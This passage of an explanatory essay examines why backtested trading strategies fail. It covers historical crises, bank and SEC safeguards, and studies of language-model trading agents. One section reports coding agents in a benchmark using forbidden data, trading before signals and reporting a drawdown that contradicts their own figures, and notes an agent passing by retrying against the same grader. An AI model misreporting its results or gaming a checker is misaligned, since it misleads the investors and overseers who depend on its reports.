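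According to the investors' complaint, such a fall in shares should have raised futures prices by 15% to 25%, but they nearly doubled. In the formula, that difference corresponds to a 2kA of 0.75 to 0.85. The BIS also found that the rise in the VIX far exceeded any change in expected volatility, and Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, notes that measures of interest rate and currency volatility moved much less. According to CFA Institute's *Volmageddon and the Failure of Short Volatility Products*, Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen (2021) likewise blame the daily adjustments and the products' large share of the futures market.

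The past data contained some warnings, because earlier episodes had shown that the bank's purchases could move the market. But the products later grew, and the number of XIV notes rose from about 9 million in June 2017 to nearly 15 million on the day of the collapse. Past returns came from a market in which the note was smaller, so they understated the risk even if every price was accurate, and regardless of how many other strategies investors had considered.

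The investors also accuse Credit Suisse of deliberately causing the collapse for profit. Their case was still in progress in March 2026, when they filed Set Capital's *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The daily adjustments could have produced the feedback without that intent, so the collapse alone is not evidence of fraud.

### How far these cases generalise

These crises are famous because the losses were large. Funds that used similar models and survived don't prompt official inquiries, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often historically validated strategies fail. The cases also don't show that selection luck is a minor problem in general, because a strategy selected because its backtest was lucky will usually just earn less than expected, which rarely makes the news.

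Hindsight also makes it too easy to find a cause. Khandani and Lo chose their simulated strategy after the August 2007 losses, and a different strategy might have pointed to other dates or a different mechanism. The LTCM inquiry was about financial stability, so it was always likely to focus on borrowing. The arithmetic still supports its conclusion, because the August 1998 loss was a small fraction of the fund's assets and investors with no debt could have waited for prices to recover.

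An explanation is more convincing if somebody gave it before the event. While XIV was still trading, the Risk.net article *Complex short Vix products draw fire as vol plumbs lows* described how daily adjustments could push volatility up in a loop, and mentioned the note's 80% trigger. This is good evidence that investors could have recognised the danger without a crash in the data. We can't judge how much weight they should have given the warning, because nobody has counted the similar warnings about products that never collapsed.

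## How banks, funds and regulators limit reliance on backtests

Banks and funds can't wait 20 years to find out whether a model works. They have to use partly unproven models, so they need ways to catch errors early and limit the damage. Regulators require some safeguards, and funds have adopted others on their own. The international test of banks' loss forecasts has published error rates, but most of the other safeguards are based on experience and custom.

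### Testing loss forecasts made in advance

Many large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a test of these models in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every day, the bank's model produces a loss figure that the next day's loss should exceed only 1% of the time. If the figure is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, the day counts as a breach. Each quarter, the bank counts its breaches over the last twelve months, or about 250 trading days. Up to four breaches put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

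Banks call this backtesting, but it differs from the backtests that investors use to choose strategies. The bank makes each forecast before it knows the outcome, so neither selection luck nor look-ahead bias can improve the result. The test also measures risk, not profit, so a bank that lost a small amount every day would pass.

A correct model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches a year on average. Suppose instead that a model's true coverage is 98%, meaning that losses exceed its forecasts on 2% of days. It should have five breaches, but its chance of staying in the green zone is

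$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}\,0.02^k\,0.98^{250-k} = 43.9\%.$$

The probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* give the following results for other models.

| True coverage | Expected breaches | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
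| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee writes that accepting green results carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. That is true of a model with 95% coverage but not of one with 98%. If trading results are normally distributed, the 98% model's loss figures are only about 12% too low, so the errors the test misses are mostly modest. The error could be larger if the distribution has fatter tails.

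A stricter cut-off would penalise more correct models. A correct model already has about a 43% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in five separate years. The Committee therefore uses three zones, and in the yellow zone it encourages supervisors to ask for more information before they act. The penalty also rises gradually. Under the current rule, published by the BIS, the multiplier in the capital requirement is 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 at five breaches and 2 in the red zone.

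During the financial crisis, UBS disclosed 29 breaches for 2007 and 50 for 2008, and Deutsche Bank disclosed 12 and 35. Luck could hardly explain these numbers, so the test detected that the models were wrong, but only after the banks had lost the money. If a model's coverage suddenly drops to 95%, it takes about 100 trading days on average for five new breaches to occur. The count is also the same whether a loss is just above the forecast or ten times as large.

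### Independent validation and limits on use

Counting breaches can show that a model is wrong without showing why. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) also asked banks to have each model examined, mainly by staff who had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. They were to study its design and data, compare its forecasts with outcomes from a period the developers had not used, and review it at least once a year.

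When a bank lacked the data to test a model properly, the guidance suggested restricting the model's use, adjusting its output or relying on other models as well. This is probably the most useful part of the guidance for a strategy with a short record, because it gives options between full acceptance and rejection.

An independent reviewer who reads the code can find look-ahead bias and missing costs. Continuing to compare a model's predictions with outcomes can reveal that market conditions have changed. The guidance offers less protection against selecting a strategy that did well in backtests by luck. It told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, but a developer could try a hundred versions and list only the last.

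The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. It still recommends independent challenge and comparing model results with real outcomes, but it lets the timing of reviews vary with the model. Validation generally comes before first use, but if a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete.

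The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of these systems.

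Both versions of the guidance cite supervisory experience, but neither gives figures on whether independently validated models fail less often. The case for independent validation is mostly common sense, since people are bad at finding their own mistakes and have little incentive to look for them.

### Advertising a record that never happened

F-Squared Investments shows what can go wrong when nobody with authority acts on an error. The firm launched in 2006 and by 2008 had $189 in revenue and more than $600,000 in losses, according to Fortune (2014). That year, it obtained a strategy developed by a wealth adviser's 20-year-old intern. F-Squared used the strategy's signals to choose exchange-traded funds, sold the result as AlphaSector, and eventually attracted more than $28 billion.

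The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2014) found that F-Squared had advertised a seven-year record as coming from real investments for clients, although the algorithm did not exist during those years. The firm had calculated the record afterwards and described it as "not backtested".

The computation was also wrong. An analyst had applied each signal a week too early, so the simulated portfolio bought funds just before their prices rose and sold them just before they fell. This look-ahead bias inflated the results by about 350%. The SEC alleged that the analyst tried to explain the possible error to the chief executive, Howard Present, in September 2008, and that the firm advertised the inflated figures for five more years. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million.

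A careful check of the dates would have found this error, and the SEC's account suggests that someone at F-Squared had already noticed it. Under the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and the analyst apparently had the competence but lacked the influence.

The SEC's current advertising rule covers misleading backtests even when the seller labels them honestly. In *Investment Adviser Marketing* (Federal Register, 2021), the SEC explains that computers can generate hundreds or thousands of model portfolios, which gives advisers an incentive to advertise only the best. An adviser may show hypothetical results only if she has procedures to ensure that they are relevant to the intended audience's likely finances and goals, explains the criteria and assumptions behind them, and gives information about their risks and limitations.

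These conditions don't include disclosing the number of trials, so even a sophisticated investor may be unable to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio. US futures regulation relies partly on standard warnings. *17 C.F.R. Subpart D—Advertising*, as reproduced by Chan Robles, prescribes a statement that simulated results "do not represent actual trading". This is true of every backtest, so the warning can't help an investor tell good backtests from bad ones.

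In a later enforcement sweep, the SEC (2023) charged nine advisers with showing hypothetical performance on their public websites without the required procedures. They agreed to pay a combined $850,000 in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. The charges concerned who could see the results, so the SEC didn't need to show that the backtests were wrong.

Advertising rules can keep weak evidence from people who can't assess it, and they hardly delay an investment. But they don't improve a strategy's later results. When the SEC adopted its rule, it said the effects on investors were hard to quantify because people might use the disclosures to make better decisions, ignore them or become overconfident.

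### Research rules inside funds

Funds can control how their own researchers search for strategies, a process outsiders rarely see. In 2019, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz published a checklist for investment researchers, *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*. They recommend that researchers have an economic reason for a strategy before looking at the results, record everything they try, and choose the sample and data-cleaning rules in advance. They also recommend accounting for trading costs, avoiding needless complexity and resisting the temptation to adjust a live strategy.

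Making choices in advance and recording every trial both address the risk of selecting a strategy that was merely lucky. Both take little time, and more backtesting was linked to larger shortfalls at Quantopian, which suggests that a record of trials is informative. The evidence for requiring an economic reason is weaker, since published return patterns lasted no better than those found by data mining, though the protocol calls for giving the reason before seeing the results.

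The protocol also says that funds should reward good research even when it doesn't produce a winning strategy. Suppose a fund pays a bonus for any backtest with a t-statistic above 2. A researcher whose ideas are all worthless would need about 44 independent attempts, on average, to earn one. If she also keeps the log, she has a reason to leave out the failed attempts. No one seems to have compared the shortfalls of funds that follow the protocol with those of funds that don't.

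A stricter option is to fix the strategy and wait for new data, as Leinweber and Sisk did when they promised to publish their next six months of results. A live record avoids both selection luck and look-ahead bias, provided the researchers report it whether the results are good or bad. It may also reveal that market conditions have changed.

Collecting new data to test a strategy takes time, and a short test leaves a lot of uncertainty. LeCompte reports in *Watsonizing Financial Markets* that a news-based model from Leinweber and Sisk beat the S&P 500 by 11.5% in a nine-month out-of-sample test in 2010, with simulated trading costs of 0.25%. If the model's lead over the index had a standard deviation of 10% a year, a model with no real advantage would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it would not justify a large investment on its own.

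### Starting with a small amount of money

A fund that doesn't want to wait can start trading with a small sum and add money in stages, mainly to limit its losses if the strategy fails. Suppose a fund plans to invest $100 million in a strategy but starts with $10 million for two years. If the strategy loses 25% in that time, the fund loses $2.5 million instead of $25 million.

By starting small, the fund gives up the profit it could have made on the other $90 million. If the strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and a volatility of 10%, the expected profit on that money is $10.8 million over the two years. If the fund thinks there is only a one-in-three chance of that edge and expects no profit otherwise, the expected cost of waiting is $3.6 million. Starting small would then be worth that cost if the chance of such a crash in the first two years were above 16%, even if the fund learned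 nothing from the trial.

A fund can't learn much about a strategy's skill from two years of returns. If it expands every strategy with a positive Sharpe ratio over that period, it will expand about half of the worthless strategies and reject about 20% of those with a true ratio of 0.6.

The fund can learn about trading costs much faster, because every trade provides a measurement. Suppose the gap between the simulated and actual price varies from trade to trade with a standard deviation of 0.5%. After 400 trades, the fund can estimate the average gap with a standard error of 0.025 percentage points. A strategy that trades many shares each month may reach 400 trades in less than a year.

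The trial has to be large enough to resemble the real investment. The SEC made a similar point when it warned advisers against investing a nominal amount just to avoid labelling the results hypothetical. Larger orders also move prices more. A common rule of thumb is that market impact per dollar traded grows with the square root of the order's size, so ten times the capital would make this cost about three times as large. A fund that jumps from $10 million to $100 million could therefore lose money on a strategy that worked well in the trial.

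Adding money in several steps lets the fund measure costs at each size, although judging returns at every step would take years. The arithmetic supports this approach, but there is little public evidence of how well it works because funds rarely publish records of strategies they abandoned early. Gradual growth also can't reveal every risk of a large position. For example, the XIV note traded for more than seven years before its issuer's purchases contributed to its collapse in one afternoon.

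## Backtests of trading strategies proposed by language models

Language models make it cheap to search for trading strategies. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had GPT-4.1 propose and backtest 100 strategies, which cost about $1.80 and took less than an hour and a half. As in any search, the winning strategy benefits from selection luck. The model may also have read about the test period during its training, a problem that older computer searches did not have.

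### How a model can remember the test period

Suppose an investor asks a model to trade as if it were January 2022. Her program shows the model only prices and news from before each simulated date, but the model has already learned from text written up to 2026, including many articles about how interest rates rose and technology shares fell in 2022. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, retain some of this knowledge and are the same on every simulated date. The model may therefore sell technology shares in January 2022 and give a sensible reason based on that month's news.

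If information about 2022 influenced a researcher's strategy through a language model, her results for 2022 are not held-out, even if she never looked at that year's data herself. The same look-ahead bias can affect a fixed rule that a model proposes, because the model may have proposed it based on reports in its training data that the rule did well.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how much models remember. He asked GPT-5.6 Luna, whose stated training cutoff is February 2026, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which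 is not reliably different from zero. Among the other models, the correlation for 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

A rough calculation shows what such a memory could be worth. If a trader bets on a share's direction every 20 trading days, is right with probability p, and wins or loses the same amount each time, her annual Sharpe ratio is

$$\frac{2p-1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\sqrt{12.6}.$$

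This gives about 2.0 for p = 0.75 and 0.2 for p = 0.53. A model with no forecasting skill could therefore produce an excellent backtest from memory alone.

In Wang's trading tests, though, the models seem to have made little use of what they remembered. He compared 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the model saw real names and dates or disguised ones. Real names and dates raised returns by 1.3 percentage points on average, mostly because the models held more shares, and did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts. In the disguised runs, the models also traded through the 2020 crash in roughly the opposite way to an agent that remembered it and acted on that memory. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

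That finding may not carry over to other models or tasks, so a researcher still needs a way to deal with memory. Disguising names and dates helps, but a fall of a third in 23 trading days followed by a new high in August is still recognizable as 2020. She could ask the model what it remembers, but *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that failing to recall something under one kind of questioning does not prove that the model lacks the information. She could also use a model trained only on text from before the test period. This works if the texts are dated reliably, but the result may not apply to the model an investor wants to use.

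The remaining option is to test only on data from after the training cutoff. For a model with a cutoff in February 2026, a test in November 2026 has about nine months of data, so the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.15. A newer model's training text may cover those nine months, in which case the researcher has to start again.

### News that reaches the simulation too early

Backtests of models that trade on news are also vulnerable to ordinary look-ahead bias. Many match headlines to prices by calendar date. A headline published at 16:05 then counts as known at that day's 16:00 close, so the simulated trader buys before the news came out.

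Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that needs no language model. The rule buys a stock after a headline reports good earnings or a better outlook, shorts it after bad earnings or a worse outlook, and holds each position for one day. With headlines matched by date, it earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When it received headlines at their actual publication times and traded at the next market open, it lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, on which the faulty date-matched version earned 1.03% per trade.

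A researcher can check for such errors by replacing all prices and headlines after some date with random ones. The model's inputs up to that date should not change. Wang tested this check on 48 planted errors, and it missed 12 when he placed the dates at fixed points in the record. Each of the 12 affected only one day, and the dates had fallen between the days on which the model made decisions. When he moved the dates to decision days, the check caught all 48.

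### What published tests report

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading with language models and checked them for safeguards against six problems, including model memory, trading costs and selection luck. They judged what each study reported and did not rerun any. They also chose the studies by hand, so their counts can't be used to estimate how common each problem is in the field.

None of the 16 studies to which the criterion applied corrected for multiple testing. None of those 16 fully dealt with model memory, and 11 did not address it at all. Of the ten studies with real market prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year, so each of their Sharpe ratios had a standard error of at least 1. The review lists four studies in its text, but six in its table, as having tested separate market periods, such as a rising and a falling market. The table adds FinCon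 and TiMi, but the text explains why neither qualifies, so four appears to be right.

FinMem tests a trading agent that stores past events in a layered memory. The paper chose the agent's attitude to risk that gave the highest return during the test. It also repeated the test five times and reported a significance test. The repetitions show how much the model's output varies from run to run, but every run used the same price history, so a risk setting that happened to suit those months would look good in all five.

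Trials can also be hard to count, because the number depends on which result the researcher reports. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a researcher tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. She has chosen among 12 candidates if she picks the combination with the best average, but among 60 if she reports the best single run. If the candidates were independent and worthless, the expected best Sharpe ratio over one year of data would be about 1.6 with 12 candidates and about 2.3 with 60.

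The choice of assets can also introduce look-ahead bias. CryptoTrade justified its choice of prominent cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although some of its tests covered 2023. FinCon considered only shares with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods, and nobody could have known at the start which shares those would be.

Li, Kim, Cucuringu and Ma (2025) used two decades of data and more than 100 securities to re-test published strategies in which language models decide when to buy and sell. According to *What survives honest evaluation?*, the strategies' reported advantages shrank substantially. Li and colleagues point to survivorship, look-ahead bias and data snooping. The models were trained on text about most of those two decades, which should have helped them, so the poor results are more convincing. Most of the added years came before the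 original tests, so the poor results probably don't mean that the strategies had stopped working.

### Skill or exposure to the market

An agent that buys shares in a rising market makes money even if it picks them at random. To separate skill from this effect, Wang ran six models from four companies through three periods of the US stock market, for a total of 91 runs. After every fifth trading day, each model received prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies and could buy or sell. It could hold up to ten shares and could not borrow or sell short. The table shows returns after simulated costs for the runs with disguised names.

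| Period | Range of the six models' average returns | S&P 500 fund | Trend-following rule | All 56 shares equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, to 11 November | −0.6% to 8.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% | 11.4% |
| 2022, falling market | −8.4% to 1.4% | −18.6% | −5.9% | −12.4% |
| 2020, crash and recovery | 0.9% to 25.4% | 17.2% | 67.4% | 40.1% |

In 2022 every model lost less than the index fund, but the smaller losses don't necessarily show skill. The models kept on average more than half of their money in cash that year, and anyone who holds half their money in cash loses about half as much when the market falls.

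Wang estimated each run's alpha, the return that such exposures do not explain, with the regression

$$r_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + e_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's daily return above the return on cash. The other terms are the daily returns from holding the market instead of cash (M), small companies instead of large ones (S), technology-heavy growth shares instead of the whole market (G), and recent winners instead of recent losers (W).

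No run had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence about any one agent. A single run's alpha had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of around 14% would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents as a group probably had little or no skill.

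Wang also replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile among these random choices, compared with the 50th expected from agents with no skill. Removing the headlines changed returns by only −0.3 points (interval −3.4 to 2.7) in 18 paired runs with two of the models.

Wang also reports that a simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. It did in 2020 and 2026, but five of the six models beat it in 2022. The rule was the best of five that he tried, so part of its lead may be luck. The 56 companies were chosen for being large today, which explains why holding all of them did so well in 2020.

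In the study's pilot with three models, adding four risk rules to the prompt raised returns by 7.3 points on average and helped in eight of nine comparisons. In a second study with one of those models, on the same periods and the same nine shares and funds, the rules lowered returns by 7.5 points. The intervals for both estimates include zero, so the rules may have had no effect on returns in either study. A developer who had stopped after the pilot would probably have kept the rules.

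The results apply to general-purpose agents that read public news about the largest US companies, whose share prices react quickly. The most capable of the six agents was a mid-size commercial model, and none had tools or private data.

### An agent's best of a hundred strategies

Wang's agents chose individual trades. *What survives honest evaluation?*, an earlier study by Gençay, instead asked a language model, GPT-4.1, to design fixed rules, and recorded every rule tested. The model could combine only approved ingredients, such as past returns and trading volume, none of which used future prices. It proposed 100 strategies for large US shares. The record contained 102 trials, including a few reference strategies.

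The best strategy bought and sold shares against their recent moves, taking account of unusual trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69 in-sample, on data from 2017 to 2021, and 0.18 on held-out data from 2022 to 2025. It earned 4.7% over those four held-out years, while holding all the shares equally earned 40.8%. The two standard measures of overfitting gave quite different warnings:

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
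|---|---|---|
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | 0.86 | The winner's score with a luck threshold of 1.21, on 2017–2021 |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | 0.01 | The winner's rank in one half of 2017–2021 with its rank in the other half |
| Held-out Sharpe ratio | 0.18, interval −0.80 to 1.14 | The winner's return with the return on cash, on 2022–2025 |

The PBO was low because most of the candidates lost money, so even a mediocre winner would have ranked above their median. The DSR compares the winner with a fixed threshold for luck rather than with the other candidates, so the poor quality of the group did not improve the winner's score in the same way. Neither measure used prices after 2021, so neither could have detected a later change in the market.

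The held-out result may not confirm that the DSR was right to withhold approval, although the study treats it as confirmation. The threshold of 1.21 implies that the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, which puts the winning strategy 3.5 standard deviations above zero. If the trials were independent and worthless, the best of 102 would reach that level only about 2% of the time. The strategy failed the stricter 2014 version of the DSR but would have passed the 2026 restatement with a score of about 0.99. Either the model's use of earlier results made a high Sharpe ratio more likely to arise by chance than the formula assumes, or the strategy had some real edge in 2017–2021 that later faded. One held-out period can't distinguish between these explanations.

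The same record shows how much a DSR depends on which trials a researcher counts. Holding all the shares in equal weights had a DSR of 0.99 when treated as a single strategy chosen in advance, but 0.45 when the study counted the agent's 102 trials.

To test whether the DSR can detect look-ahead bias, the study also built a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in-sample and 51.5 on held-out data, and its DSR was 1.00, so neither the DSR nor the held-out test caught the leak. A Sharpe ratio of 35 is implausibly high, but a smaller leak would be harder to spot.

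Preventing the agent from using future prices does not remove anything the model learned about them in training. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so its training text could have covered most of the held-out years. Any such knowledge would have helped its strategies in those years, which makes their failure stronger evidence against them.

The best strategy from a search with a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, fell from a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 to −0.33. But five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 all found strategies that made money on the held-out data, with Sharpe ratios from 0.59 to 0.70. Their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29. A fund tracking the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.67 over the same years, so even if the strategies' returns weren't due to luck, an investor could have done about as well for the risk by holding the fund. The five results are also not independent confirmations, because all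 five searches arrived at the same type of strategy and three arrived at nearly identical versions.

If thousands of investors ask the same model for a strategy and receive similar answers, they will hold similar positions. Crowding of this kind was behind the losses of August 2007. Xu and colleagues note that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has named shared models and data as a possible source of such crowding.

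Human strategies did no better under the same tests. Gençay submitted the rules he used for his own trading, which made 34% on gold between 2007 and 2016. On held-out data from 2017 to 2025, they lost 13%, while gold gained 257%. Only ordinary holdings, such as an S&P 500 fund, had a held-out Sharpe ratio reliably above zero. A profit on held-out data also proved little, since a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over those nine years.

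### Searches that are allowed to find nothing

Most searches report their best strategy, however weak it is. In his second study, Gençay changed the search so that it could end without accepting a strategy. After each trial, the program recalculated the luck threshold from the number and spread of the trials so far. It accepted a strategy only if its score exceeded that threshold, and checked again at the end of the search.

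With this correction, 36 of 37 searches found no acceptable strategy. All 16 searches without it returned a strategy because they had no rule for rejecting their best result. These counts don't show whether the rejected strategies were any good, so the table gives the median Sharpe ratio on held-out data. For searches that rejected everything, it uses the strategy they would otherwise have returned.

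| Search | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| US shares, GPT-4.1 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| US shares, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Exchange-traded funds, GPT-4.1 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| US shares with company accounts, GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The correction changed whether the searches ended in a recommendation. It did not help them find better strategies, nor was it meant to. The 95% interval around the held-out Sharpe ratio contained zero for all 53 searches, including the one that produced the only accepted strategy, which had a ratio of 0.58.

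These intervals typically extended 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so they are weak evidence that the strategies were worthless. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would have about a one-in-four chance of an interval entirely above zero. The correction may have rejected something useful in the last row of the table. Gençay did not test the correction on strategies known to work, so it is unknown how many good ones it would miss.

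He also tried stopping a search once the luck threshold had stayed above the best score for three trials in a row. Those searches ended after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 each instead of $1.80, with similar held-out results. Stopping early saves money if there is nothing to find, but it would miss a good idea that comes up on the thirtieth trial.

If a program computes a threshold from the record of a search, the search can influence that threshold, so someone other than the searcher should control how it is set.

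The 100 strategies in a typical search were much less varied than their number suggests. Gençay's summary says that they amounted to "6 to 8 effectively independent return streams". This figure comes from a measure based on eigenvalues, which estimates how many unrelated patterns account for the variation in the strategies' returns. A second measure, the Kish effective size, uses the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between N strategies:

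$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\bar\rho}.$$

It gave 10 to 32 effective trials for the same searches, while counting distinct combinations of ideas gave 22 to 44. Gençay kept the full count of about 100 in his threshold. That seems the safer choice, because simulations by Nikolopoulos showed that using an effective number of trials can greatly understate the role of luck in selecting the best strategy.

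One independent researcher ran both studies with the same software and mostly the same data, so a software error could affect all the results. He reduced that risk by fixing the second study's rules before running it and publishing the records needed to check its decisions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 are also weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model might propose better strategies, but it would not shorten the time needed to show that they work.

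### When the model also builds the backtest

Gençay's agents used a backtest program he had written. An investor who asks a general-purpose agent for a strategy may also leave it to find the data, write the simulation and report the results. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four coding agents and one model without tools do this. The coding agents included Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol.

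Another language model played an investor with a particular strategy in mind. It opened with a vague request and gave details only when the agent asked. The agent had to find prices online, avoid data from after a stated date, and submit a backtest with its trades. Programs then recalculated the results from those trades. The study did not measure whether the strategies would make money.

None of the 150 sessions passed every check. Of the 120 sessions with the four agents, 25 delivered the strategy the investor wanted. Of those, 15 also used only data from the permitted dates, and 14 of the 15 also avoided trading before the signal. In all 14, the delivered trades failed to reproduce the returns in the session's report.

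The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 of the 150 sessions. In 15 of these, the agent used data from after the permitted date or traded before its signal, and in 29 it did not supply the trades or prices needed to check its returns. One report from Kimi Code gave a largest loss of 18.96%, within the investor's limit of 20%, but the agent's own figures showed a loss of 21.91%. The agent also bought recent winners when the investor wanted recent losers. A language model judging the sessions from the conversation and report would have accepted 17 of the 35, so asking a second AI to read the report is a poor substitute for recalculating the numbers.

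The pass rate of zero overstates the problem somewhat. Nearly every session failed two of the strictest checks, and two sessions would have passed without them. The agents had at most six turns of five minutes each, and 70% of their turns ran out of time. But two financial experts examined 60 of the failed sessions and blamed the agent in 53 of them.

The agents can also improve with feedback. A version of Claude Code that kept notes between sessions passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 attempts per task. But it repeated the same tasks with the same grader, which is a bit like tuning a strategy on a held-out period until it passes. Its first attempt at a new task would be a fairer test.

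### Live contests between AI traders

In a live contest, neither the model nor the researcher can know the outcome in advance. Xu and colleagues describe several such contests from 2025. DeepFund ran teams of agents on real-time data in March and April, and later extended the test through the second quarter. Agent Market Arena combined four agent designs with five language models to make 20 competitors, and also ran a version in which they voted. The contest covered two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September. LiveTradeBench ran for 50 days.

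LiveTradeBench only simulated its trades, and the review could not establish that DeepFund placed its trades through a broker. Both left out trading fees. Their returns, though measured live, are therefore not evidence of what an investor would have earned with real money.

The contests were also far too short to rank the models. Over two months, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.4. If each of Agent Market Arena's 20 competitors had a true Sharpe ratio of zero and their results were independent, the highest ratio among them would average about 4.6. They traded the same four assets, so their results were probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the highest ratio would average about 2.0, which most investors would still find impressive.

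Suppose one model's true annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5 higher than another's, which is a large difference. A contest between them would need to run for about 32 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 if their results were independent, or about six years if the results had a correlation of 0.8. Both models would be obsolete long before the contest ended in either case.

Organisers could at least run each model several times at once, because a model's own choices also vary by chance. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model on the same data ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst of the six models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. More runs make it easier to tell models apart over one period, but they do not show how the models would do in a different market.

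Wang reports that thousands of such agents are already trading with their users' real money, and cites a six-month record of two groups of them by Barton and colleagues (2026). Six months is too short to judge any one agent. The record of a whole group is more useful, because it shows the average result and includes the agents that failed, provided nobody removes them.

### The best evidence of success

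The most promising results come from giving language models the narrower task of rating headlines as good or bad news for a company. Wang cites earlier research in which ratings from GPT models predicted how share prices continued to move after the news. The headlines appeared after the models' training cutoffs, so memory can't explain the result. The effect was stronger for small companies, whose shares are more expensive to trade.

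Wang found a weaker version of the same effect among large companies. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.021 with next-day returns (t-statistic 2.5), even when he released each headline at its actual publication time. A simple count of positive and negative words had a correlation of 0.005, so the model seems to have extracted information from the headlines that the word count missed. But a trader would have had to replace 82% of the top-rated shares every day, and a cost of 0.027% per trade would have eliminated the profit.

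Some evidence also supports strategies that language models design, including the gains on held-out data of the Bitcoin strategies in *MadEvolve*. The TiMi paper reports results from live trading, but Xu and colleagues point out that it does not reconcile its returns after costs across the historical, simulated and live tests.

None of these results shows that a language model has reliably beaten the market with real money. But the public evidence may be too pessimistic, because a fund with a profitable model has good reason to keep it secret. Wang's tests also gave every agent the same public information, so we can infer little from them about a model that uses private data or can trade within seconds of the news.

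## What the trading evidence implies for other strategies proposed by advanced AI

Investors who chose strategies for their backtests usually got much worse results afterwards. The argument from precedent is that people outside finance should expect the same when an AI proposes a strategy and they can judge it only on logged data. It depends on five premises:

- The AI chose its proposal because it scored well on the log.
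- It scored many alternatives on the log, and nobody counted them.
- The record is short compared with the size of the claimed improvement.
- The AI may already know how the logged cases turned out.
- Conditions will differ once people use the strategy.

A bank's loan records are a good test of these premises. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that used a scorecard built from 13 characteristics to accept 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit. Of the accepted borrowers, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. Suppose the bank gives these records to an AI, which proposes a new lending policy and reports that it would have reduced defaults.

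### A score with missing outcomes

An AI that has the records will probably use them to choose its policy. The policy's score on them will then be too high, because the selection favors policies that did well by luck. If the AI designed the policy without the records, for example from published research on household debt, they are a fair test.

Lending also has a problem that trading mostly avoids, because the bank doesn't know whether the 5,780 rejected applicants would have repaid. If the new policy approves some of them, nobody can compute the policy's default rate from the log. Testing the policy only on approved applicants doesn't solve this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests misstate a lending model's accuracy across all applicants.

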